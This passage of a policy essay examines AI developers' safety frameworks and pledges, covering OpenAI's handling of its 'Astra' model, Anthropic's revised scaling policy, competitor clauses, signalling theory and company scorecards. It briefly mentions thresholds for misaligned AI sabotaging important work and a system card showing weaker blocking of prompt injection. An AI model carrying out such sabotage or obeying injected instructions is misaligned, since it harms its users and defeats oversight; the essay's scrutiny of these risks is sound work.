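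But it is hard to say what standard Astra had to meet. The 2025 framework gives example safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but it applied the Critical threshold to Astra before publishing an update. So there was no published pass mark to compare with the 91.5% refusal rate. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. By November, it had described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

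The promise to "halt further development" is also less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying the missing safeguards itself, without anyone else's approval. It continued some training of Astra under tighter controls, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a halt.

OpenAI's four posts about Astra also leave out part of step 6. They present each decision as the company's ("we believe") and don't report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary, but OpenAI promises the public only the reasons for releasing the model.

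### Why most thresholds are in words

Most thresholds depend on vague words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "many". If a model crosses a threshold by breaking into "many" well-protected systems, a company that wants to release it has some reason to decide that "many" means a high number.

The companies argue that precise tests go out of date. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it said they might miss new risks or be much stricter than the danger justified. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is at an early stage. Astra's perfect score supports this argument, since a threshold tied to ExploitBench would have depended on a test that OpenAI no longer fully trusted.

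Even numerical thresholds require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is among the most precise in the three frameworks. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

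Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a year's progress is a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and two years' progress is 9 × 9 = 81. Progress at double speed would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one.

Even so, Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July change addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. This is defensible, but it means AI could do a great deal of Anthropic's research without triggering this part of the definition. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February,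 before the current version took effect, Anthropic (2026) had already said that ruling out an earlier AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident the company must be that they work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems easier to fix than the problem with the thresholds. A company could keep describing dangerous abilities in words and still state how often a safeguard may fail before the company has to delay a release.

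### Clauses about competitors

All three companies allow themselves to consider what their competitors do, because a safeguard at one company does less good if another offers the same dangerous ability without it. Google DeepMind says of its framework as a whole that some measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

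Google DeepMind has a looser clause, which lets it consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The company can also accept its security for model weights as adequate if it matches that of similar models elsewhere. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that an April 2026 update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The clause somewhat weakens this improvement because the company can sometimes match its competitors' security instead of meeting the higher standard.

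These clauses could let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. OpenAI's version guards against this better than Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI must keep its standard above the other company's and publicly admit that it has lowered its requirements. But a standard slightly above a very low one would meet the first condition. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase is therefore probably the more important protection, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

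### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic has gone furthest in separating what it will do itself from what it thinks everyone should do. It promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The company replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

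The current policy sets the company's plans beside its recommendations for the industry.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present safeguards or stronger ones, including filters, access controls and rewards for finding flaws | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
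| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses; give policymakers advice on detecting the threat early | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security for model weights |
| Misaligned AI could sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
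| AI automates research in fields such as AI itself | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic mostly promises actions for itself and recommends results for the industry. Its own promises are easier to check, since an outsider can see whether it has published a report. They are also weaker, because the company could complete every promised action and still have a dangerous model. For known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations as well, though it gives no guarantee. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but can't promise a level of safety on its own. Anthropic writes of the recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to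 following them unilaterally".

Anthropic commits more firmly to publishing risk reports and maintaining a Frontier Safety Roadmap than to meeting the roadmap's targets. The roadmap sets detailed targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company promises to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a target merely because it can't reach it.

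Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix to the policy adds three promises that depend on what competitors do. They matter mainly when a model has crossed, or is about to cross, the threshold for automated AI research.

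- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
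- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. This promise doesn't depend on the AI research threshold.

Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. Such a race seems at least as likely as the two situations the promises cover. The omission is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone could do harm in that case. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is much weaker than the promise it made in 2023.

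In such a race, Anthropic would have to publish its reasoning. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, its report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to press for regulation. Outsiders would then at least know that the company was relying on this argument.

### Who has the last word

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it only makes recommendations on safeguards and release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on both. Company leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", or block a release by failing to reach a recommendation.

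The same executives are responsible for the company's revenue, so they have a reason to accept more risk than the advisers would. OpenAI's case for the arrangement is mostly implicit. A committee that could block decisions by delaying might stop an urgent safety measure as easily as a release, and clear responsibility makes it harder for anyone to blame the committee later. The framework also includes a fast track for risks that develop quickly. The board is the main check on the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but the framework doesn't require approval from either before a release.

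At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, share the decision. They normally approve a risk report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the risks posed by other developers play a major role in the decision to go ahead. This extra check is sensible because executives in a race might be too easily convinced by the argument that their competitors are worse.

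### The right to amend

A company can also change a rule it finds too strict. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The companies defend such changes by pointing out that they are writing rules for systems that don't exist yet and will sometimes get them wrong.

In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, having used the extra days to improve them. It concluded that the deadline encouraged rushed work and extended the interval to six months. The explanation is plausible, and outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it, but a company that relaxes a deadline after missing it should expect some suspicion.

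Some amendments strengthen the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it added a requirement to disclose every redaction, but it also reduced who must receive the full report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It gave the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information as its reasons for the reduction. Google DeepMind (2025) also made its framework stricter in one respect in April 2026, adding a lower tier of thresholds so that it can act on some risks earlier.

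OpenAI changes its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, less often. It promises to review the document at least once a year but doesn't promise to revise it. In May 2026, it used a separate document to explain how it meets the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after the first warnings about Astra, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to reflect more capable models.

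Anthropic makes changes to its framework easier to follow than the other two companies do, because it keeps the old versions online and records the differences. However, it only has to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. A notice period of a few weeks, with an exception for urgent safety measures, would let employees and outsiders object while the old version still applied.

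## When does a pledge tell outsiders anything about the company?

A pledge tells outsiders something about a company only if a less careful company would not have made it. If every developer promises to test its models before release, whatever it intends, the promise doesn't help anyone find the careful ones. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, starting with job applicants.

### Signalling in the job market

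An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when applicants' own choices, such as getting an education, give the employer reliable information. He called such choices signals.

In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the others half as much. It doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units would leave a less productive worker with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the lower wage, and a more productive worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. So only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as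 a sign of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works too.

The sorting depends on the difference in costs. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also found that a requirement can survive even when it conveys no information. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education but only 1 to anyone without. Every worker then gets the education, because each would be worse off without it. Safety frameworks may be becoming uninformative in the same way, since a large developer now gains little by publishing one but would look bad if it refused.

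A signal can also sort people by the wrong quality. Spence pointed out that education might be easier for people who are good at one kind of work but not for those who are good at another. A pledge to pay for expensive outside testing may separate rich AI companies from poor ones more than careful ones from careless ones. A signal also doesn't need to do any good in itself. In his example, raising the education requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 units only adds to the burden on the productive workers. In principle, a company could make a pledge that was expensive enough to be credible but did nothing for safety.

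### A small model of a pledge

A job applicant already has the degree when the employer sees it, but a company makes a pledge before it keeps or breaks it. A simple model of pledges therefore has to include some chance that outsiders catch a company breaking its pledge.

Suppose a company gains B if it makes a pledge that its audience believes. Keeping the pledge costs a careful company k1 and a careless one k2. The careful company's cost may be lower because it already employs safety staff, or because it wanted to do the work anyway. If a company breaks the pledge, outsiders find out with probability p, and the company then loses F in reputation, business or fines.

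A company that stays silent gets 0. A careless company that pledges gets B − k2 if it keeps its word and, on average, B − pF if it doesn't. It will stay silent only if both amounts are negative. A careful company will pledge if B is greater than k1. The pledge therefore separates the two when

k1 < B < min(k2, pF)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The table works this out for B = 100, k1 = 40, k2 = 150 and F = 400. These are invented numbers, not estimates for any real company.

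| What the company does | Result if outsiders catch 15% of breaches | Result if outsiders catch 30% of breaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful company pledges and keeps its word | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Careful company pledges and breaks its word | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Careless company pledges and keeps its word | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Careless company pledges and breaks its word | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
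| Either company stays silent | 0 | 0 |

If a broken pledge has a 15% chance of being penalized, both companies pledge, and the careless one breaks its word for an expected gain of 40. An observer who gave even odds that a company was careful would still give even odds after hearing it pledge. At 30%, the careless company does best by not pledging, so a pledge identifies the careful company with certainty. The switch happens at 25%, where the expected penalty equals the benefit.

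If the chance of getting caught were below 10%, even the careful company would break its pledge, because the expected penalty would be less than the 40 it costs to comply. In the model, careful companies keep their promises because complying costs them relatively little and someone might notice if they didn't, so the model doesn't have to assume they are honest.

Even if the chance of detection stays at 15%, a penalty above about 667 would make the pledge informative by deterring the careless company. The audience could also make pledges more informative by giving companies less credit for announcing them. If the audience's belief were worth only 50 to the company, the careful company would still gain 10 by pledging and complying, while the careless one would expect to lose 10 by pledging and cheating.

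The model simplifies a good deal:

- **The audience never adjusts.** In reality, people give less credit to a pledge they doubt. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the audience's confidence, so that it is worth 100 at certainty and 50 at even odds. At 15% detection, about two-thirds of careless companies would then pledge, and the observer's confidence would rise from 50% to 60%. The pledge would convey a little information instead of none.
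- **There are only two kinds of company.** A real company can be careful about biological weapons and careless about manipulation.
- **Nobody breaks a pledge by accident.** Real companies do, and the most open ones are the easiest to catch, as with Anthropic's late tests.
- **The benefit comes all at once.** If customers or officials gave their trust in stages as evidence came in, a company would gain less by cheating.

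Spence deliberately studied people who look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI companies are few and prominent, and they make pledges repeatedly. For them, F should include the credibility they would lose on every later pledge, which makes their promises somewhat more believable than in the one-off model.

### Cheap talk and safety washing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing to make, an idea Crawford and Sobel formalised in 1982. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, applies the idea to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how green it is. It classes publishing a net-zero pledge, endorsing a voluntary framework and joining a sustainability index as nearly costless signals. Retrofitting a factory is a costly signal because it requires more than the work of a communications team.

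Statements that carry no penalty for being false can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two drivers who want to avoid a collision can believe each other about which way they will turn. An AI company and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, so some of what the company says about danger is believable. Their interests diverge over how much revenue the company should give up to make a disaster slightly less likely, and most safety pledges concern that tradeoff.

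Critics have adapted the word "greenwashing" to AI. They accuse a company of ethics washing if it uses ethical principles or advisory boards to look responsible without changing what it does. Safety washing is the same charge about safety. It can mean breaking a pledge, making one that requires nothing, or presenting bad results in a flattering way. Only a company that breaks its pledge is like the careless company in the model.

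*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes how Anthropic presented declines in safety. The researchers found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective than before at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic reported both declines but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regard the pattern as common to frontier developers.

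This is a milder charge than concealment, since Anthropic published the evidence its critics used. But it matters for p, the chance of getting caught, because many people will read the headline of a system card and few will read the details.

A pledge's wording can also become less informative as more companies adopt it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies a related idea from evolutionary game theory, that a signal gets its meaning from how a community uses it. A phrase like "responsible development" may once have distinguished a few developers from the rest. Now that it is widely used, an outsider should probably ignore it and look at what the company has spent or given up.

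### Four ways to make a promise costly

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner describe four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The categories come from international relations, where Quek derived them in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

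| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | AI examples from CSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing and registration requirements |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that track the use of chips in data centres |
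| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret; helping to develop standards |

Most pledges that AI companies publish are attempts to restrict the companies' own future choices. A company gives up nothing when it makes one, so outsiders can learn something from the pledge only if people would notice a breach and care about it. The small model describes this kind of signal.

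A single action often combines several kinds of cost. Quek's example is a country that builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory. The construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining the base is an installment cost. A company that opens a safety laboratory has already spent the money on the building, but an outsider should also ask whether it still pays the staff three years later. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra was an installment cost. OpenAI could stop the monitoring, so its value as a signal depends on people being able to see that it continues.

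Small costs may not add any credibility. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory and to judge how likely it was to carry out the threat. He varied how much the threat cost the country, from 0 to 2 to 10 on a ten-point scale. A cost of 10 made the threat more convincing than a cost of 0, whether the cost was sunk, tied-hands, installment or reducible. A cost of 2 did so only when it was reducible. A territorial dispute between imaginary countries is very different from AI safety, but if people react to companies in a similar way, a modest safety budget would add little to a company's credibility, and one large sacrifice would add more than several small ones.

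### Two release decisions and a later one

The CSET report uses the four categories to compare how OpenAI and Anthropic released their early chatbots.

OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks liked it, but according to the report, it was less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Four months earlier, the company had released ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", built on a model that its customers already used widely. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI probably didn't intend ChatGPT as a signal, but the launch affected how people saw the company's attitude to safety more than the system card did.

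Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. It concludes that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible and showed that the company was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report in her role at CSET, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

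The comparison is useful because it looks at what the companies did as well as what they published. It may give Anthropic a little too much credit. A delay is a good signal only if outsiders know about it and can rule out other reasons, such as an unfinished product. They also have to guess how much money the company would have made by releasing sooner. A company that releases a strong chatbot second still gets most of the benefits of having one.

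Anthropic provided a clearer example on 7 April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic decided that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible. It gave selected technology partners access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could strengthen their defences first.

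This time outsiders could see the restraint as it happened, and it was probably expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that frontier developers depend on the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was writing about government limits on access, but every week of voluntary delay also uses up part of that period. However, Anthropic also benefited, because news that a model is too capable to sell is very effective advertising. The same decision might therefore have cost a cynical company less than it appears to.

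### Companies can change after they pledge

The small model assumes that a careful company stays careful and that its costs stay the same. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why this is a problem when the technology could become very powerful. The paper is about whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them, but both difficulties it identifies also apply to companies.

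One difficulty is called the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial later, if whoever made the promise stands to gain much more from breaking it. For example, an aggressive country could behave well for years, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then renege.

Suppose the careful company in the model makes its pledge in the first year, when complying costs 40. In the third year, the pledge requires it to delay an important AI model, and the cost rises to 130. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 120, so breaking the pledge now costs 10 less than keeping it. The company has already benefited from the pledge, and outsiders who correctly identified it as careful in the first year would be wrong to rely on that in the third.

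The type shift problem is that a company's intentions can change after it makes a pledge, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) listed four recent departures from OpenAI: its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams. OpenAI's older pledges are therefore partly evidence about people who no longer work there. The departures don't show that the company became less careful, since people change jobs for many reasons.

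Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees," actions that make it very difficult or impossible for the sender to break its word later. An AI company could come close by giving an outside body the power to veto certain releases, if its executives could not revoke that power. No one would then need to estimate how much the company valued its reputation. Because this kind of promise is so hard to break, it is unattractive to a company that expects to need flexibility.

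### When rivals can make commitments to each other

Companies also consider their competitors when they make pledges. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a race to see when voluntary commitments lead to safe conduct.

In their model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. Skipping them makes it s times as fast but creates a risk r that a disaster will wipe out its winnings. Two reckless developers reach the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones, but keep it with a probability of 1 − r. The pair is therefore better off being safe if s(1 − r) is less than 1.

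That isn't enough to make each developer choose safety, because a reckless developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. When developers copy whatever has worked well for others, safety wins without outside help only if 3s(1 − r) is less than 1. The simulations mostly used s = 1.5, so the two boundaries are at risks of about 33% and 78%.

Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race, but a commitment takes effect only if both sides agree. A developer can refuse and race recklessly, which counts as honest in the model, or it can commit and cheat. If it cheats, its opponent may slow it down at some loss to itself. In another version, an outside institution such as the European Union punishes the cheater. A developer following the most important strategy commits, acts safely if the other side also commits, punishes it if it cheats, and races recklessly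 if it refuses.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the two developers together | What spreads without commitments or punishment | What spreads with commitments and peer punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 33% | Recklessness | Recklessness | Developers refuse to commit and race openly |
| About 33% to 78% | Safety | Recklessness | Conditional commitment at lower risks; safety without any commitment at higher ones |
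| Above about 78% | Safety | Safety | Mostly safety without any commitment |

Commitments matter most in the lower part of the middle range. There, a developer gains no advantage by refusing to commit, because conditional developers respond by racing just as fast. A developer that commits and then cheats is punished by being slowed down. This works best when punishing barely slows the punisher, for instance if it slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by only 0.3. If it slows both by 1, some cheats survive.

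The researchers prefer this system to punishing all recklessness, which in their simulations discouraged fast development even when the risk was low and speed was better for everyone. Their preference depends on the model's questionable assumption that a disaster makes the reckless developer lose its winnings but hurts no one else. If a disaster could kill members of the public, recklessness would be much harder to justify, even at a risk well below 33%.

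Real pledges also lack most of what makes commitments effective in the simulation, where the opponent sees a breach and can punish it in the next round. OpenAI can't slow Google down if Google skips a test. The closest real equivalents are Anthropic's promises that depend on what its competitors do. The Joint Commitment gives its six signatories no way to punish one another. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce such agreements, and that damage to a cheat's public reputation might also work as a punishment.

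### Who is listening?

The benefit B in the small model combines the reactions of several audiences, and they probably respond very differently.

Customers may not care much about a pledge. In a Stanford GSB piece (2019), political economist Neil Malhotra noted that some evidence had suggested consumers respond to price and pay little attention to corporate responsibility. A bank that buys an AI model for its fraud department has more reason to care, but mostly about harm to itself, so it may value a promise about data security more than one about biological weapons.

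**Employees** can often see whether the company is doing what it promised, which makes them a more demanding audience. For them p may be far above 30%, though much depends on whether they can safely tell anyone else. A company that competes for researchers who worry about AI risk therefore has practical reasons to make serious pledges and to keep them.

Investors can't easily observe a company's safety work, so in principle they need costly signals too. But a signal that convinces them the company is careful might also lead them to expect lower earnings. If each week of delay is as expensive as Ball argues, a promise to delay releases could reduce the company's value. Axios raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's pause in August 2026. Toner called the pause a positive sign and said that developers need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios pointed out that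 nothing guaranteed they would, and that the outcome would depend partly on market pressure.

The public doesn't always recognise a good signal. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, some participants had a strong reason to carry out a threat and others didn't. Those with a strong reason were more likely to spend money on a signal, so the signal was evidence that a player would follow through. But their opponents were no more likely to back down when they saw it.

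The evidence is better for **legislators and activists**, but it comes from environmental policy. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own pollution. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less interested in strict government rules, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part.

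A pledge that nearly every company makes doesn't help outsiders tell the companies apart, yet it is the kind most likely to persuade officials that they don't need a law. In related experiments with environmentalists, the share of companies taking part mattered more than how far-reaching the reforms were. The Joint Commitment is fairly close to this kind of pledge, since its signatories include most of the leading American developers of frontier models.

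### Do pledges forestall regulation or prepare for it?

Many critics think companies make mild pledges to keep governments from imposing strict requirements. Companies usually reply that voluntary practice comes first because nobody can write a sensible law about tests that don't exist yet.

The theory behind the charge is older than the AI debate. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that because citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, companies can prevent one by improving their behaviour just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

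Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide improvements worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up slightly better off than if it had campaigned for the law, and the companies avoid the rest of the law's burden.

Even a pledge that forestalls regulation can be good for the public. The 1998 version of the paper by Maxwell and colleagues sets out conditions under which self-regulation benefits some people and harms nobody. They also found that American companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, increased. If this is right, companies restrain themselves partly because they fear a law, and a government that ruled out legislation would weaken voluntary measures.

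The argument is less reassuring for AI. In the example, the public receives improvements worth 6, but if outsiders can't tell whether an AI company has kept its pledge, they may give up the campaign in return for much less. A company can also withdraw its pledge once pressure for a law has faded.

Announcements do not always reduce the demand for laws. In other experiments published in 2019, news of companies changing their practices could increase public support for legislation requiring the same changes, though the effect depended on people's politics. An announcement may show voters that a problem exists and that it can be solved. This supports the companies' side of the argument, as does the fact that safety frameworks began as Anthropic's own initiative and later became a legal duty in California.

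The lobbying record contains evidence for both sides. Critics can point out that legislators dropped outside evaluation from the California and New York bills, and that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for proposing transparency rules first and binding limits later, and accuses the company of watering down past bills. It accepts that Congress currently lacks the will to do more, but argues that a company that predicts such severe dangers should work harder to change that.

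However, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #168* that OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill that makes outside evaluation compulsory. An endorsement can be empty talk too, particularly if the company expects the bill to pass anyway or a federal law to override it. But OpenAI supported the kind of requirement that had failed in other states, which is at least some evidence against that charge.

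A company's lobbying on laws that would make its pledge mandatory is probably the best way to tell the two motives apart. A company that keeps an expensive promise spends money that its rivals can save, so it should usually want a law that holds them to the same promise. If it fights such a law, outsiders have reason to ask whether it meant to keep the promise. One case of opposition doesn't settle the matter, because the bill may be badly drafted or the company may object to 50 different state rules. Opposition to every version would be harder to explain.

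Both accounts can be true of the same pledge. A voluntary framework can make a mild law easier to pass and also make a strict one less likely by giving legislators something reasonable to copy. This would fit the pattern CSIS found in state bills. The signatories of the Joint Commitment suggested turning it into law. If a bill in Congress would do that and give the auditors real powers, what the companies tell legislators about the bill will be better evidence of their intentions than the accord they signed.

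## What can outsiders learn from public documents?

Most outsiders can detect a broken pledge only from what companies publish, such as system cards, safety frameworks and blog posts, and from what companies tell them when asked. Researchers and campaigners have used this material to score companies against a checklist, have experts grade them, and track changes in their policies. These methods measure different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

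### Scoring promises against a checklist

The White House commitments of 2023 set no standard for judging whether a company had met them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. They applied these to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every case independently, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

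One indicator concerns employees who might steal a model. The White House text calls for "a robust insider threat detection program", so the researchers looked for a document showing that each company had one. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy included an insider risk programme among its security measures. Adobe and Amazon got no point. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Adobe, and none for Amazon that applied specifically to Nova, its main family of models.

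The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more widely.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score | A detail behind the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarks and similar tools | 4 | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default |
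| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the risks on the White House list |
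| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding reports of vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 23% as the average for protecting model weights. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the detailed grid but is listed in the text among the eleven companies with none. The lower figure fits the researchers' statement that no company got full marks.

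A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe, for example, had disclosed that it red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the testers had covered. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reports required companies to publish their work, so a company could have met the other seven privately.

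Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights, since the description might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much risk. This is a fair argument for more disclosure, but outsiders still can't tell a company with weak security from one that keeps quiet about strong security.

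A point doesn't prove much either. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to reward constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. A point also doesn't show that the company acted because of its pledge.

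The ranking is less reliable than the broad groups. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator. Anthropic got four points by default because it didn't make audio or image models. Without those indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%, the same as Google's score. The public-reporting commitment also counts for more than twice as much as the one on model weights, because the researchers drew seven indicators from the first and three from the second. If every commitment counted equally, the overall average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

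The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because membership itself helped companies earn two of the points for sharing information. Those two points are worth about 7 percentage points, so most of the gap would remain without them.

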